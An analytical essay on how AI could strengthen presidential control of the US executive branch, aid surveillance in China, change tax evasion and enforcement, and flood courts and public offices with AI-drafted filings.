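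The regulator got full compliance by changing the product, which is cheaper than catching offenders and needs no surveillance. Nobody fined the drivers, and they could still take the wheel and roll through a stop sign themselves. The recall may well have been good policy, since entering an intersection without stopping can increase the risk of a crash. But it suggests that a regulator will find it much harder to approve code that tells a car to break a rule than to overlook thousands of drivers who each bend it.

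### The cognitive proxy

Rozenshtein argues that the unitary executive theory, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president personally, has never described how the government works. He illustrates this with Harry Truman's 1952 prediction that his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen." A single president oversees nearly 3 million civilian employees in some 400 agencies, and even an official who wants to obey may not know what the president thinks about an issue such as organic food labels.

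Lawyers have fought over the theory mainly as a question of whom the president may fire. The Supreme Court largely settled that question in June 2026, when it ruled 6 to 3 that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In a separate case, the Court did not let the president fire a Federal Reserve official, the National Constitution Center reported. But a president who can fire officials doesn't necessarily know what they are doing, and Rozenshtein expects AI to provide that knowledge.

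Developers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, giving more weight to recent ones. Officials would then have to submit their memos, permits and rulings to the model before acting. White House staff would regularly show the president a sample of the model's decisions and use the president's responses to correct it. Officials could use the model to get a presidential opinion even on matters the president had never heard of, such as a wetlands permit.

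Rozenshtein's closest real example is from early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency reportedly used Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to sort federal employees' replies to mass emails about their jobs. He has since admitted that he doesn't know how far the project got. The government could use the same method to search all its email for signs of disloyalty. Meta could not have stopped the department from using Llama 2, because anyone can run an open model. A company that controls access to its model has more control over how it is used, which is why the later dispute over military use of Anthropic's Claude mattered.

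Asylum cases show the difference between widening power and controlling it. Software that let the government decide ten times as many cases would widen its reach, but if thousands of officers still judged them, the results would reflect thousands of opinions. A proxy that scored every application would let the White House shift all the decisions at once by changing one setting, toward refusal under one president and approval under the next. A proxy could also make the government do less. A president who disliked pollution rules could have it reject every proposed inspection, which would increase the president's control while reducing the state's capacity to regulate.

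### Officials who refuse, leak or delay

If officials followed orders perfectly, the country would lose a check on the president that the Constitution's text doesn't mention. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) compare human officials with AI agents that obey the president. Civil servants have legal protection for refusing to break the law and may fear prosecution under a later president. They also have consciences, careers and friends outside the government. An AI agent has none of these reasons to refuse, so it would refuse only if someone designed it to.

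Leaks would become rarer too. The public learned of the My Lai massacre, the torture at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance programs that Edward Snowden disclosed because people inside the government spoke up. Agencies will build their AI systems to keep secrets, so O'Keefe and colleagues expect officials to give these systems the most controversial work. Involving fewer people also makes a leak less likely. If each person who knows about an abuse has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, a program with 500 staff has a more than 99 percent chance of leaking, while one with five staff has about a 5 percent chance.

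Delay gives judges time to halt a policy while agencies are still carrying it out, and they lose that time if software finishes the work in an afternoon. O'Keefe and colleagues add that people harmed online might be unable to prove that the government was responsible, because an AI agent has no badge to identify it as the government's.

These human checks are slow and unreliable. The My Lai killings took place in March 1968, but the public did not hear of them until November 1969. Officials also leak for selfish reasons and delay lawful policies. Still, the loss of these checks would be hard to reverse. Scholars call an agency that has let software take over its cases a system-level bureaucracy, and such an agency would have few people left who saw enough to object.

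The 2025 lecture presented the transformation as close at hand, but O'Keefe and colleagues conceded in their May 2026 essay that the best AI systems had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works. They expect government to go on adopting software more slowly than business does. Hammond bases his forecast of decline on this same lag, while O'Keefe and colleagues treat it as time in which to write rules.

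### DiNapoli, Goldsmith and the case for obedience

Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, agrees that AI will strengthen presidents, but argues in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026) that they would gain more from sending facts up to one model in the Oval Office than from sending their opinions down to every agency, as in Rozenshtein's forecast. He imagines a central program connected to separate agents for areas such as defense, diplomacy and the treasury, each reading classified and public data. John F. Kennedy could have asked such a program to assess his options during the Cuban missile crisis, when the CIA badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island.

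Such a model would be easier to build than a proxy in every office, and fewer rules would restrict it. Most limits on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict surveillance of Americans, and the Presidential Records Act might require the White House to keep the president's questions and the model's answers. DiNapoli also asks whether a president may delegate to a machine a decision that the Constitution gives to the president alone. He warns that a model that tends to agree with the president could create an echo chamber, which would worsen the president's judgment even as the model provided more information.

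In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 conversation with Rozenshtein, the law professor Jack Goldsmith doubted that a model could copy a president's preferences at all. He cited a US strike on a boat off Venezuela that September, after which a commander ordered a second strike. President Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted the second one. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have approved it if he had expected no bad publicity. If so, Trump's preference depended on the publicity he expected, and a model could not infer that preference from his past speeches.

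Rozenshtein replied that a proxy only has to represent the president better than the existing staff do. It would be least useful for famous decisions, which close advisers already watch, and most useful for the millions of routine rulings on benefits, immigration and import fees that no political appointee sees. When Goldsmith asked whether the argument assumes that developers have solved alignment, Rozenshtein similarly answered that AI systems only need to be better aligned with the president than human officials are.

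That is a lower standard than perfection, but average accuracy may be the wrong measure. When officials misunderstand the president, they make different mistakes, many of which cancel out or stay local, whereas a proxy makes the same mistake in every agency. The UK AI Security Institute has found that advanced models are becoming harder to oversee, which makes such an error harder to catch.

Goldsmith also asked what would happen to deliberation. When departments argue over a policy, they bring up facts the president didn't know, and presidents sometimes change their minds. A model of what the president already thinks can't supply those facts. Goldsmith suggested that a sensible president would delegate, perhaps by training separate models on trusted cabinet secretaries. Rozenshtein accepted this and agreed that government incompetence could slow the whole process. He narrowed his claim,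 saying that even a presidency 10 percent more powerful would matter a great deal because the office is already so strong compared with Congress.

The exchange left open whether obedience would be bad. The officials who slow a president down are unelected. *The Unitary Executive Needs a Legislative Counterweight*, an essay in the Daily Journal, accepts that presidential control of agencies arguably improves accountability, since voters can punish a president for a policy but not an independent commissioner. On this view, a bureaucracy that ignores an elected president's lawful instructions threatens democracy, and AI that carries them out faithfully would be an improvement.

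Rozenshtein's own test is to imagine the other party holding the same power. He also argues that a balance among the president, Congress and career officials expresses the public's will better than the president alone. The democratic case for a stronger president is strongest for routine policy and weakest for anything that affects the next election. Voters can remove a president who enforces a pollution rule badly, but may not be able to remove one who uses every agency against the opposition. The *Daily Journal* essay likewise calls for a stronger Congress alongside a stronger president.

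### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One possible compromise, which researchers call law-following AI, is to have AI obey the president unless an order is illegal. Developers already train models to refuse some requests, and in principle could train a government model to refuse unlawful ones. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether such systems could also comply with court orders automatically, answer congressional subpoenas, or report abuses to a committee without waiting for a human whistleblower.

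It is hard to decide whose view of the law the model should follow. Within the executive branch, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issues opinions that agencies treat as binding. If the model follows those opinions, a president can get around it by appointing a lawyer who will write opinions approving what the president wants to do. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the office may need reform for this reason. If the model reaches its own conclusions, it can block an elected official in cases where judges disagree. The model could instead obey only final court rulings, but these can arrive years after the harm.

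Rozenshtein is unsure how to teach a model what following the law means, and the political obstacles may be greater. He also suggests that Congress could require its own approval before agencies deploy powerful systems, or end emergencies after 30 or 60 days unless it renews them. A president could veto either law. Even a model that never broke the law would not replace every human check, because many orders that officials have resisted or exposed were legal but cruel or foolish.

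### The evidence from China

Rozenshtein points to China as a preview of these dangers, and says its social credit system shows what is possible once cameras, financial records and automated scoring work together. Drinhausen and Brussee (2021), in *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report for the German research institute MERICS, described a much less unified system. They found that the government had never planned a single score for each citizen's behavior. It was building files on whether people and companies complied with the law, and agencies had trouble sharing the data. Brussee later called the score "more bogeyman than reality" in *China's social credit score*, and said other kinds of surveillance were more invasive.

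Many agencies run their own versions, which *Trust is good, control is better*, a dissertation from Leiden University, traces to the fragmented and experimental way China is governed. The government has continued to expand the system for businesses, and in March 2026 it published an *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*. Rating a company's compliance is more like a credit report or a restaurant inspection than automatic punishment of every citizen.

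One finding about social credit does support Rozenshtein, though it fits his fifth mechanism better than his second. The system the government promotes as a national model monitors and rewards government employees more intensively than ordinary citizens, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary of research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas. Leaders there seem to have wanted to discipline officials as much as the public.

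Research on facial recognition provides better evidence that AI can help a government suppress opposition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, and records of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. When unrest in a prefecture (an area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

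Testing whether the purchases worked was harder. Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the AI had caused the unrest. The economists used the weather to get around this. They identified weather that makes local unrest more likely on days when there is also unrest elsewhere in China, then checked whether it had less effect in places where police already had more AI. Leaving out the control variables, their main estimate is

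$$\text{unrest} = 0.92\,W - 0.01\,A - 0.23\,(W \times A)$$

where $W$ is how favorable the weather is to unrest and $A$ is the amount of facial recognition that local police had already bought, each in standard deviations from its average. With an average amount of AI, a one-unit rise in $W$ goes with 0.92 units more unrest. With AI one unit above average, the figure is 0.69, or a quarter less. The result does not mean that AI cut all unrest by a quarter.

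Beraja and colleagues found no clear effect from AI bought by schools, hospitals and other agencies outside the police. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects well-run local governments having both more technology and fewer protests. Cameras without facial recognition had no effect either, but facial recognition had a larger effect when combined with cameras. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer new officers and put more of them at desks. But the police chose where to buy AI, and the margin of error on the 0.23 estimate runs from about zero to 0.45. The economists say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

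Their data end in 2020, early in China's pandemic controls, which tested digital enforcement on a far larger scale. Health apps gave each person a green, yellow or red code that determined where they could go. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from traveling to a protest over their frozen savings. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that such errors and abuses built up the anger behind the protests that November, after which the government abruptly dropped most of its restrictions. The Henan episode also shows that technology can extend a state's reach without giving national leaders control over how it is used, since local officials, not the national leadership, misused the codes.

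Anastasopoulos and Lian think better AI won't fix the underlying problem, because real threats to a government are rare. If software that is 99 percent accurate searched a million people for ten dissidents, it would probably find all ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alert in a thousand would be right. Police can investigate the false alarms and make enemies, or raise the threshold and miss some of the dissidents. People also change their behavior once they learn what the software flags.

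This objection is strong against predicting who will rebel but weaker against perfect enforcement. Expired visas and unpaid tax bills are recorded and common, so alerts about them would more often be correct. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the state already knows whom it is looking for. A government may also care less about false alarms than they suppose, because people who believe they are constantly watched will often censor themselves.

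Recent counts of protest do not show how well the technology works. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* recorded 5,343 acts of dissent that year, 44 percent more than in 2024, so surveillance had not ended protest. *China Dissent Monitor 2026* recorded 846 in the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier. But Freedom House's researchers attribute much of the drop to a censorship campaign that began in February. After it began, protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by about half.

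Censorship on this scale gives some support to Rozenshtein's fear of information dominance. He also cites GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose leaked documents described AI that writes personalized propaganda. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the more a government suppresses dissent, the fewer examples its censorship models have to learn from, and that posts from foreign platforms are a poor substitute because Chinese users have their own coded language.

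China's leaders also still depend on people. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* describes a dense network of neighborhood committees, local party officials and community police stations that supports the surveillance cameras. A cognitive proxy would have to direct or replace these people, and the Chinese research offers little evidence about whether it could do either.

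## Tax collection when both evasion and auditing get cheaper

Tax authorities and taxpayers can both use AI, whereas Chinese police had facial recognition and protesters mostly didn't. Both sides can use it since a program that can write convincing false accounts has much in common with one that can check accounts for signs of forgery. Hammond's scenario for the Foundation for American Innovation, in which AI accountants help drive down the IRS's audit rate, assumes that taxpayers gain more from AI than the IRS does.

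The convoluted partnerships in that scenario could be entirely legal. Tax avoidance means using the law's rules to owe less, while evasion means breaking the law by hiding income or inventing expenses. A partnership pays no income tax itself and passes its profits and losses to its partners, some of which may be partnerships too. The most complex have many tiers and sometimes hundreds of thousands of partners, according to *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), an audit by the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Elaborate structures require expensive advice, so a dentist won't buy one that would save her \$20,000 a year but cost \$50,000 a year to run. She probably will if AI cuts that cost to \$1,000.

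Legal avoidance leaves no unpaid tax for auditors to recover, so only legislators can stop it, by changing the rules. But complex partnerships also hide illegal evasion, because an auditor has to trace the money through every tier to find out whether the partners reported it.

An essay on Econlib predicts the opposite, that AI would make the tax law itself easier to simplify. Germany's tax code is notoriously complex, and the essay argues that tax advisers lobby to keep it that way because complexity brings them clients. If AI handles complicated returns for almost nothing, the advisers lose revenue and have less to spend on lobbying. Before that happens, they might win a rule requiring a human professional to approve every AI-prepared return. The essay also doesn't mention that taxpayers whose software can handle a complicated code have less reason to demand a simpler one.

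### When evasion pays

A person considering illegal evasion can compare its cost with its likely gain. Call the tax owed $T$, the cost of evading it $c$, the chance of detection $p$ and the penalty rate $f$. Someone who escapes detection keeps $T$, while someone the agency catches has to pay $T$ plus a penalty of $fT$. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, therefore evades if

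$$c < T(1 - p(1 + f))$$

Suppose a plumber owes \$10,000 in tax on cash income and has a 5 percent chance of being caught evading it. The penalty is 75 percent of the unpaid tax, the US rate for civil tax fraud. The plumber would pay \$875 on average, which is 5 percent of the \$17,500 in tax and penalty, so evasion gains \$9,125 before costs. Evasion loses money if false records and a cooperative accountant cost \$12,000, but it gains \$8,625 on average if AI produces the records for \$500.

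To deter the plumber again, the agency would have to raise the chance of detection to about 54 percent, or legislators would have to raise the penalty to 18 times the tax. If AI let the agency catch ten times as many evaders with the same staff, detection would reach 50 percent, which is still slightly too low. However, the agency would never need a rate above about 57 percent. An evader who gets caught pays 1.75 times the tax, so above that rate evasion loses money on average even if it costs nothing to arrange.

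The formula predicts far more cheating than occurs. The IRS audits about 0.3 percent of individual returns, yet it projects that taxpayers will eventually pay 86.9 percent of what they owed for 2022. The formula leaves out prison, shame, dislike of risk and the belief that cheating is wrong. It also treats each evader separately. If thousands of people use the same AI tool, their false records may share a pattern, and an agency that learns the pattern could catch many of these evaders at once. But the formula fails mainly because an audit is only one way to get caught, and for most kinds of income it isn't the most likely one.

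### Income that someone else reports

Employers, banks and others sent in 4.5 billion reports of wages, interest and other payments in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the IRS's *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*. That year the agency closed 987,460 cases in which a tax return didn't match these reports, almost twice the number of audits, and assessed \$5.9 billion in extra tax. In another 592,773 cases, it used the reports to work out what people owed when they hadn't filed a return.

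An AI-written return, however convincing, can't change the wage record that the employer has already sent to the tax agency. If the chance of detecting hidden wages is 95 percent, an employee who conceals \$10,000 of tax loses \$6,625 on average, even if the software is free. Many employees also have little tax left to evade, because the employer withholds it before paying them.

The IRS's latest measured misreporting rates, from returns for 2014 to 2016, follow this pattern closely. People misreport about 1 percent of income when an employer or other payer reports it and withholds tax. They misreport 6 percent when the payer reports the income but doesn't withhold tax, and 55 percent when payers report little or none of it, as with the earnings of a sole proprietor such as the plumber.

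The gross tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. The IRS projects it at \$696 billion for 2022, of which \$539 billion comes from people and businesses that filed returns but reported too little. *IRS Estimates a \$606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, from the think tank Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, traces \$179 billion to individuals' income with little or no third-party reporting, including \$117 billion from sole proprietors. Cheap forgery is most useful for this kind of income. Its spread might have little effect on the tax collected on wages, unless many employees become self-employed or, as Hammond expects, income shifts from labor to capital. Even then, banks and brokers would report much of the capital income.

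These figures cannot show whether AI has increased evasion. The IRS estimated how people behaved from audits of 2014 to 2016 returns, then assumed they behaved the same way in later years. If AI had doubled cheating among sole proprietors since then, the projected tax gap for 2022 would be the same. Measuring the change would require auditing a random sample of recent returns and comparing the results with those of a similar sample from before people had AI tools. Ordinary audit results wouldn't be enough, because the IRS chooses those returns for looking suspicious.

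### Fake invoices before and after AI

Businesses can also evade tax by claiming expenses they never had. Under a value-added tax (VAT), a firm charges tax on its sales and subtracts the tax it has paid to suppliers. At an 18 percent rate, a false invoice for 100,000 rupees of supplies cuts the firm's tax bill by 18,000 rupees.

Firms were buying fake receipts well before generative AI. In *Ghosting the Tax Authority*, Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues (2023) used transaction-level tax records from Ecuador to study "ghost firms", which exist only to issue fraudulent receipts. About 5 percent of firms used them each year, and ghost transactions made up 14 percent of those firms' purchases. Large firms and firms with high-income owners often bought from them. Many of the amounts fell just below thresholds in the financial system, which suggests that the people involved knew which payments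 would attract attention.

The same kind of fraud continues in India. In April 2026, tax officials in Delhi announced that they had found bogus invoices worth about 4 billion rupees, which supported 606 million rupees of false tax credits. The Week's *Fake invoices of around ₹400 crore for ₹60 crore input tax credit* (2026) describes a supplier with no real business and an address in a co-working space. Such a scheme doesn't need AI, because invoices were already easy to forge and the harder parts are registering a company, moving money through banks and finding customers. AI may matter more for small traders who could never find or afford a ghost firm, though this is a guess.

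Many governments have responded by making fake invoices easier to detect. More than 40 countries now require firms to report individual transactions, often as they happen, according to *When enforcement goes digital* (2026), a brief from the research organization International Growth Centre. If both the buyer and the seller must report a sale, software can reject a buyer's claim for a tax credit when no seller has reported the sale. A forger then has to set up a seller that reports the sale and disappears before paying the tax, which is riskier than writing a fake invoice.

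The IGC finds that small firms spend more on complying with these systems than they pay in VAT, while large firms spend the equivalent of 15 to 20 percent of their VAT payments. The same AI software that makes it cheaper to lie could also reduce compliance costs for small firms by helping with their bookkeeping.

Simpler digital changes have also given tax agencies better information. In Eswatini, the tax researcher Fabrizio Santoro found that a rule ending cash payments of tax was associated with an increase of about 17 percent in tax paid, although companies' payments also became less accurate. In Senegal, Czajka, Diouf and Santoro found that online filing cut missing entries in tax returns by more than 90 percent. Total formal employment calculated from these fuller returns was at least 20 percent higher than the figure from paper returns. Both changes produced the kind of records an AI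 auditor would need, though neither required AI.

### Flags that nobody follows up

Identifying a likely cheat recovers no money until an official acts. In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) tested this in an Indian state. They trained a model on several years of tax returns to recognize firms that didn't exist, and inspectors visited the firms it flagged. They left a randomly chosen group of firms uninspected to compare outcomes with and without a visit.

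The model accurately identified fake firms, both on past data and in the field, but the inspections produced no significant increase in canceled registrations or recovered tax. Barwahwala and colleagues attribute this to selection bias (the firms involved weren't representative) and to the difficulty of fitting the model into the tax department's existing procedures. If a department takes months to cancel a registration, a fake firm can finish its work first, even if the software finds it early.

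Another Indian policy had more effect. *GST Blocking* studies enforcement against firms that passed goods and services tax credits to their clients without paying the tax themselves. It found that the targeted firms didn't start paying, but they stopped filing returns at twice the previous rate, and their clients paid more net tax. Putting a seller of false credits out of business can therefore raise money from its customers even if the seller never pays.

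Software can also flag more suspects than a tax agency could investigate. *Identifying tax evasion in Mexico with tools from network science* (2021) used two models to search for firms that resembled known evaders. One flagged 149,921 taxpayers and the other 128,227, with 43,650 on both lists. The models were trained on evaders the authorities had already caught, so they could miss people who cheated in a new way. *A network and machine learning approach to detect Value Added Tax fraud* (2021) reports that the Bulgarian tax agency's rules marked 15,000 VAT returns a month as high-risk, further checks cut these to 500, and audits confirmed about 100 cases of fraud. Better software could shorten the list of suspects, but someone would still have to prove each case.

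The IRS had a similar failure without using AI. In October 2023, it wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets contained a discrepancy. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that 163 didn't reply and another 182 sent answers that the agency rejected. In April 2024, officials decided to audit none of them. The replies had gone through two successive reviews, and by then little time remained before the usual three-year limit on audits. Managers also wanted the staff for other work, including audits of large partnerships that an AI model had helped choose.

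### How the IRS chose 82 partnerships

Those audits are the best available test of how well AI works against the complicated structures in Hammond's forecast. Tax specialists identified the kinds of transaction that suggest a high risk of underpayment. A machine-learning model then scored 282,884 returns for 2021 from partnerships with assets of more than \$10 million, and picked out 1,617 of the largest for consideration. Staff narrowed these to 150 across different industries and chose 78 for audit. They later added four more because of related transactions.

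By the end of 2025, the IRS had closed 36 of the 82 cases, 33 of them (92 percent) with no change to the return. The no-change rate for all partnership audits of 2021 returns was 47 percent. This comparison is biased against the model because audits that find nothing tend to finish sooner, so the rate will probably fall as the remaining cases close. But even if all of those end in a correction, 40 percent of the 82 audits will have found nothing, which is only slightly better than the usual 47 percent.

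An audit that changes nothing doesn't prove that the return was correct. The IRS acknowledges that its audits have trouble detecting sophisticated evasion by partnerships, so auditors may have missed evasion by some of the 33 partnerships. This also makes the model harder to improve, because the agency can't tell which of the model's selections were mistakes. The IRS made these selections in late 2023 with a tool that ranked returns by risk factors, so the results don't show whether a current AI agent could read a partnership's contracts and trace its income through every tier.

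The agency also ran the model only once, which excluded 2,204 returns that arrived after February 2023. TIGTA warned that this gave large partnerships a way to escape a layer of review. A tax adviser's AI could look for such gaps. The IRS has agreed to close this one by running the selection several times a year.

### Audit rates, staff cuts and automated notices

The collapse in audits that Hammond predicts had already happened for large partnerships before AI accountants could have caused it. TIGTA reports that the number of partnerships with at least \$10 million in assets rose from 140,577 for 2011 to 334,686 for 2023, while the audit rate fell from 2.7 percent to less than 0.1 percent. If the IRS had kept auditing about 3,800 a year, as the 2011 figures imply, growth in filings would have cut the rate only to about 1.1 percent. Most of the fall came from the IRS doing fewer audits. The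 rate for 2023 may rise because the IRS can still open more audits of recent returns, but the rate was already down to 0.1 percent for 2019.

Congress gave the IRS extra money in 2022, partly to reverse this decline, and later took much of it back. Then the Trump administration cut the workforce. Between January 2025 and January 2026, 31,273 employees left or agreed to leave, and the agency hired about 2,000, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot Report*. The net loss was 28 percent of the staff. Those leaving included about a third of revenue agents, who audit the more complicated returns.

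The staff cuts quickly reduced audits. The IRS started 30 percent fewer audits of individuals in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2024, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To \$93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), which describes another TIGTA report. The division for small businesses and the self-employed paused new audits from March until the fiscal year ended in September. New partnership audits fell from 6,709 in 2023 to 1,589 in 2025, but most of that drop came in 2024, while the agency was still hiring. TIGTA also attributes the drop to a reorganization and training delays, so the staff cuts worsened an existing problem.

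Automated enforcement held up much better than audits. The IRS sent about 3.2 million notices in 2025 to individuals who hadn't filed returns, after sending none in 2023, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*. The agency had paused many automated notices during the pandemic and restarted them in 2024. Total enforcement revenue fell only 5 percent in 2025, to \$93.8 billion, even though revenue from audits fell 35 percent. Collecting tax that the agency already knew about brought in 87 percent of the total.

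Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose 12 percent in the first five months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. This increase does not establish that software has replaced the missing staff. Revenue per employee in the automated collection system rose 88 percent in 2025, but TIGTA cautions against reading this as a productivity gain. Restarted notices brought in extra money, and the calculation used year-end staff numbers, after many employees had left. Audits can also take years to produce revenue, so the revenue lost by not starting them will show up later.

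The IRS can thus collect a known debt with few people, but it still needs skilled staff to discover most hidden income. Underreporting accounts for 77 percent of the tax gap, and the work of finding it suffered most in 2025. Politicians weakened the agency, and there is no sign that AI-assisted evasion forced them to. Evaders benefit from both cheaper forgery, which lowers $c$, and fewer auditors, which lowers $p$.

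### Why cheap audits reach low earners first

When auditors are scarce, an agency tends to do the audits that take the least staff time. The clearest case is the IRS's automated audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit. For 2021, the most recent year with nearly complete figures, the IRS audited 0.7 percent of returns that claimed the credit, compared with 0.2 percent of returns with incomes between \$100,000 and \$500,000. The rate was much higher, 6.6 percent, for incomes of \$10 million or more.

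In the 2025 fiscal year, the IRS closed 93,857 audits of credit claimants, 99 percent of them conducted by mail, and proposed an average of about \$6,200 in extra tax. It closed only 4,060 audits of people with incomes of at least \$10 million, mostly through field examinations, and proposed an average of about \$279,000. The high-income audits take much more skilled work, so these averages don't show which kind brings in more per hour of staff time. But one study in which the IRS took part, cited by TIGTA, found that the agency recovers \$20 for every dollar it spends auditing complex partnerships.

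Audit rates fell for both groups as the IRS's resources shrank, but they fell further for the well-off. Between the 2015 and 2021 tax years, the rate dropped from 1.2 to 0.7 percent for credit claimants and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent for people with incomes between \$1 million and \$5 million. The 2025 cuts may widen this difference. That year, the additional tax the IRS proposed after audits by mail rose from \$6 billion to \$7.7 billion, while the total from field audits continued to fall.

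AI could reverse this pattern if it made complicated audits much cheaper, since a simple audit by mail already costs the IRS little. This is partly because the claimant does much of the work. A mother may have to use school records, medical records or a landlord's letter to prove that her child lived with her for more than half the year, and she can lose the credit if she misses the deadline. An AI assistant could help her find the right documents and write a convincing reply. The IRS would then receive more and longer replies and have fewer people to read them.

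## AI-drafted lawsuits, appeals and requests in courts and public offices

Longer replies to audit letters are one example of a wider problem. Many public services stay within their budgets partly because applying takes effort. People who could win an appeal or a lawsuit may never file one because they don't know the rules, can't write the document or give up on the forms. AI removes much of that effort but doesn't add officials to decide the extra cases, which is why Samuel Hammond expects lawsuits to overwhelm US courts in the 2030s.

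Suppose a benefits office turns down 10,000 people a year, and an appeal is worth an average of \$300 to each, allowing for the chance of losing. If preparing an appeal costs 9,000 of them \$400 in time and worry, and the other 1,000 only \$200, only those 1,000 would appeal. If AI cuts everyone's cost to \$50, all 10,000 could appeal, even with no change in the rules. An office with enough staff for 1,200 appeals a year would have a backlog of 8,800 after the first year. Real applicants respond less sharply, since many people leave money unclaimed even when claiming is easy.

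In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026), Schmitz, Hammond (Lewis, not Samuel) and Chan use the term "agentic flooding" for a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service that is caused by the public's use of AI and seriously strains the service. The term covers the use of ordinary chatbots as well as AI that acts on its own.

AI can flood an office with more requests or with more complicated ones. Software that tells people which benefits they qualify for mostly adds requests, while software that drafts their letters mostly adds pages. Some letters to Germany's social courts, which decide benefit disputes, ran to more than 4,000 pages, and a limit of one request per person would not make them shorter. AI text can also be slow to work with. Lawyers who draft bills for the US House of Representatives report that cleaning up AI-written drafts takes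 longer than writing from scratch, according to *Building the Canals Before the Flood*, an essay by the advocacy group RadicalxChange.

### Eighty-four cases in eleven countries

Schmitz and colleagues searched 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries, including Brazil and Estonia. They used a language model with web search to identify 2,288 services that might be experiencing flooding, and further model runs to gather evidence on most of them. A human reviewer then decided which to keep. Each case had to meet three conditions: AI could plausibly have made requests easier to make, demand had changed in a way that fitted this, and an official or a reputable outside source had publicly attributed the change to AI. Eighty-four cases in 11 countries met all three. Half involved both more requests and more complex ones, and most of the rest involved only greater complexity.

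In 87 percent of the cases, people used a language model to produce legal or official-sounding text with little effort. They generally still found the right office, filled in the form and submitted it themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of AI agents working through government websites on their own, but officials would have trouble spotting them. A form that an agent has filled in with a name, a date and an amount looks like any other form, without the recognizable style of a long AI-written letter.

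The more serious cases include lawsuits in German social courts, civil claims in Britain and South Korea, and objections to property valuations in the Netherlands. In these services, a successful claim brings money or obliges officials to do more work, and the difficulty of filing had been almost the only limit on the number of claims. Tax offices have similar weaknesses. Elsewhere the strain has been moderate, and Schmitz and colleagues think a collapse is unlikely.

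The collection can't show how much of the extra demand AI caused, because the researchers included only services where someone had already blamed AI. Just 25 of the 84 cases have figures on volume over time. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many officials to have made the same mistake independently. But the officials may not be independent, because they read the same news about AI, and an overloaded agency has an interest in blaming something other than its own delays.

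Australia's freedom-of-information requests, one of the 84 cases, show the risk. In 2025, the government proposed new fees for requests, and ministers blamed AI bots for many of the requests, according to The Nightly's *Labor's blame of 'AI bots, foreign actors, criminal gangs' for FOI attack*. But officials admitted to a Senate hearing that they couldn't tell whether any requests came from AI bots, as Johnson (2025) reported in *No bots about it*.

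The case for blaming AI is stronger at Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for workplace disputes. It received a little over 30,000 applications a year until about 2023 and expected 50,000 to 55,000 in the year to June 2026, according to Dynamic Business. Its president, Adam Hatcher, said the "only reasonable inference" was that AI was the main cause, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. New laws had also widened the tribunal's powers, but Hatcher said the growth was in older kinds of claim, such as unfair dismissal, HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* reports. This deals with the new laws as an explanation, but ruling out worse treatment of workers by employers would take evidence about the workplaces themselves.

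### Self-represented plaintiffs in US federal courts

Better figures come from the US federal courts, which publish data on their cases. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. Self-represented, or pro se, cases, in which a litigant sues or defends a lawsuit without a lawyer, made up about 11 percent of the total for nearly two decades, including 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release. The share rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

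The details fit the explanation that self-represented filings grew because drafting became easier. Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs, while the number of defendants without a lawyer fell. The growth was concentrated in kinds of cases that people had often handled alone before, such as civil rights and foreclosure. There was little growth in fields such as patents, where a litigant needs expertise throughout. All but six states had more self-represented filings in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022, so a change in one court's rules can't account for the growth.

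Shah and Levy also looked for AI-written text directly by running a commercial detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 10.5 percent of those from 2025 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Because each year's sample is small, the 2026 figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 24 percent. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, which are overrepresented in the public archive used, so the rate among people without lawyers may well be higher.

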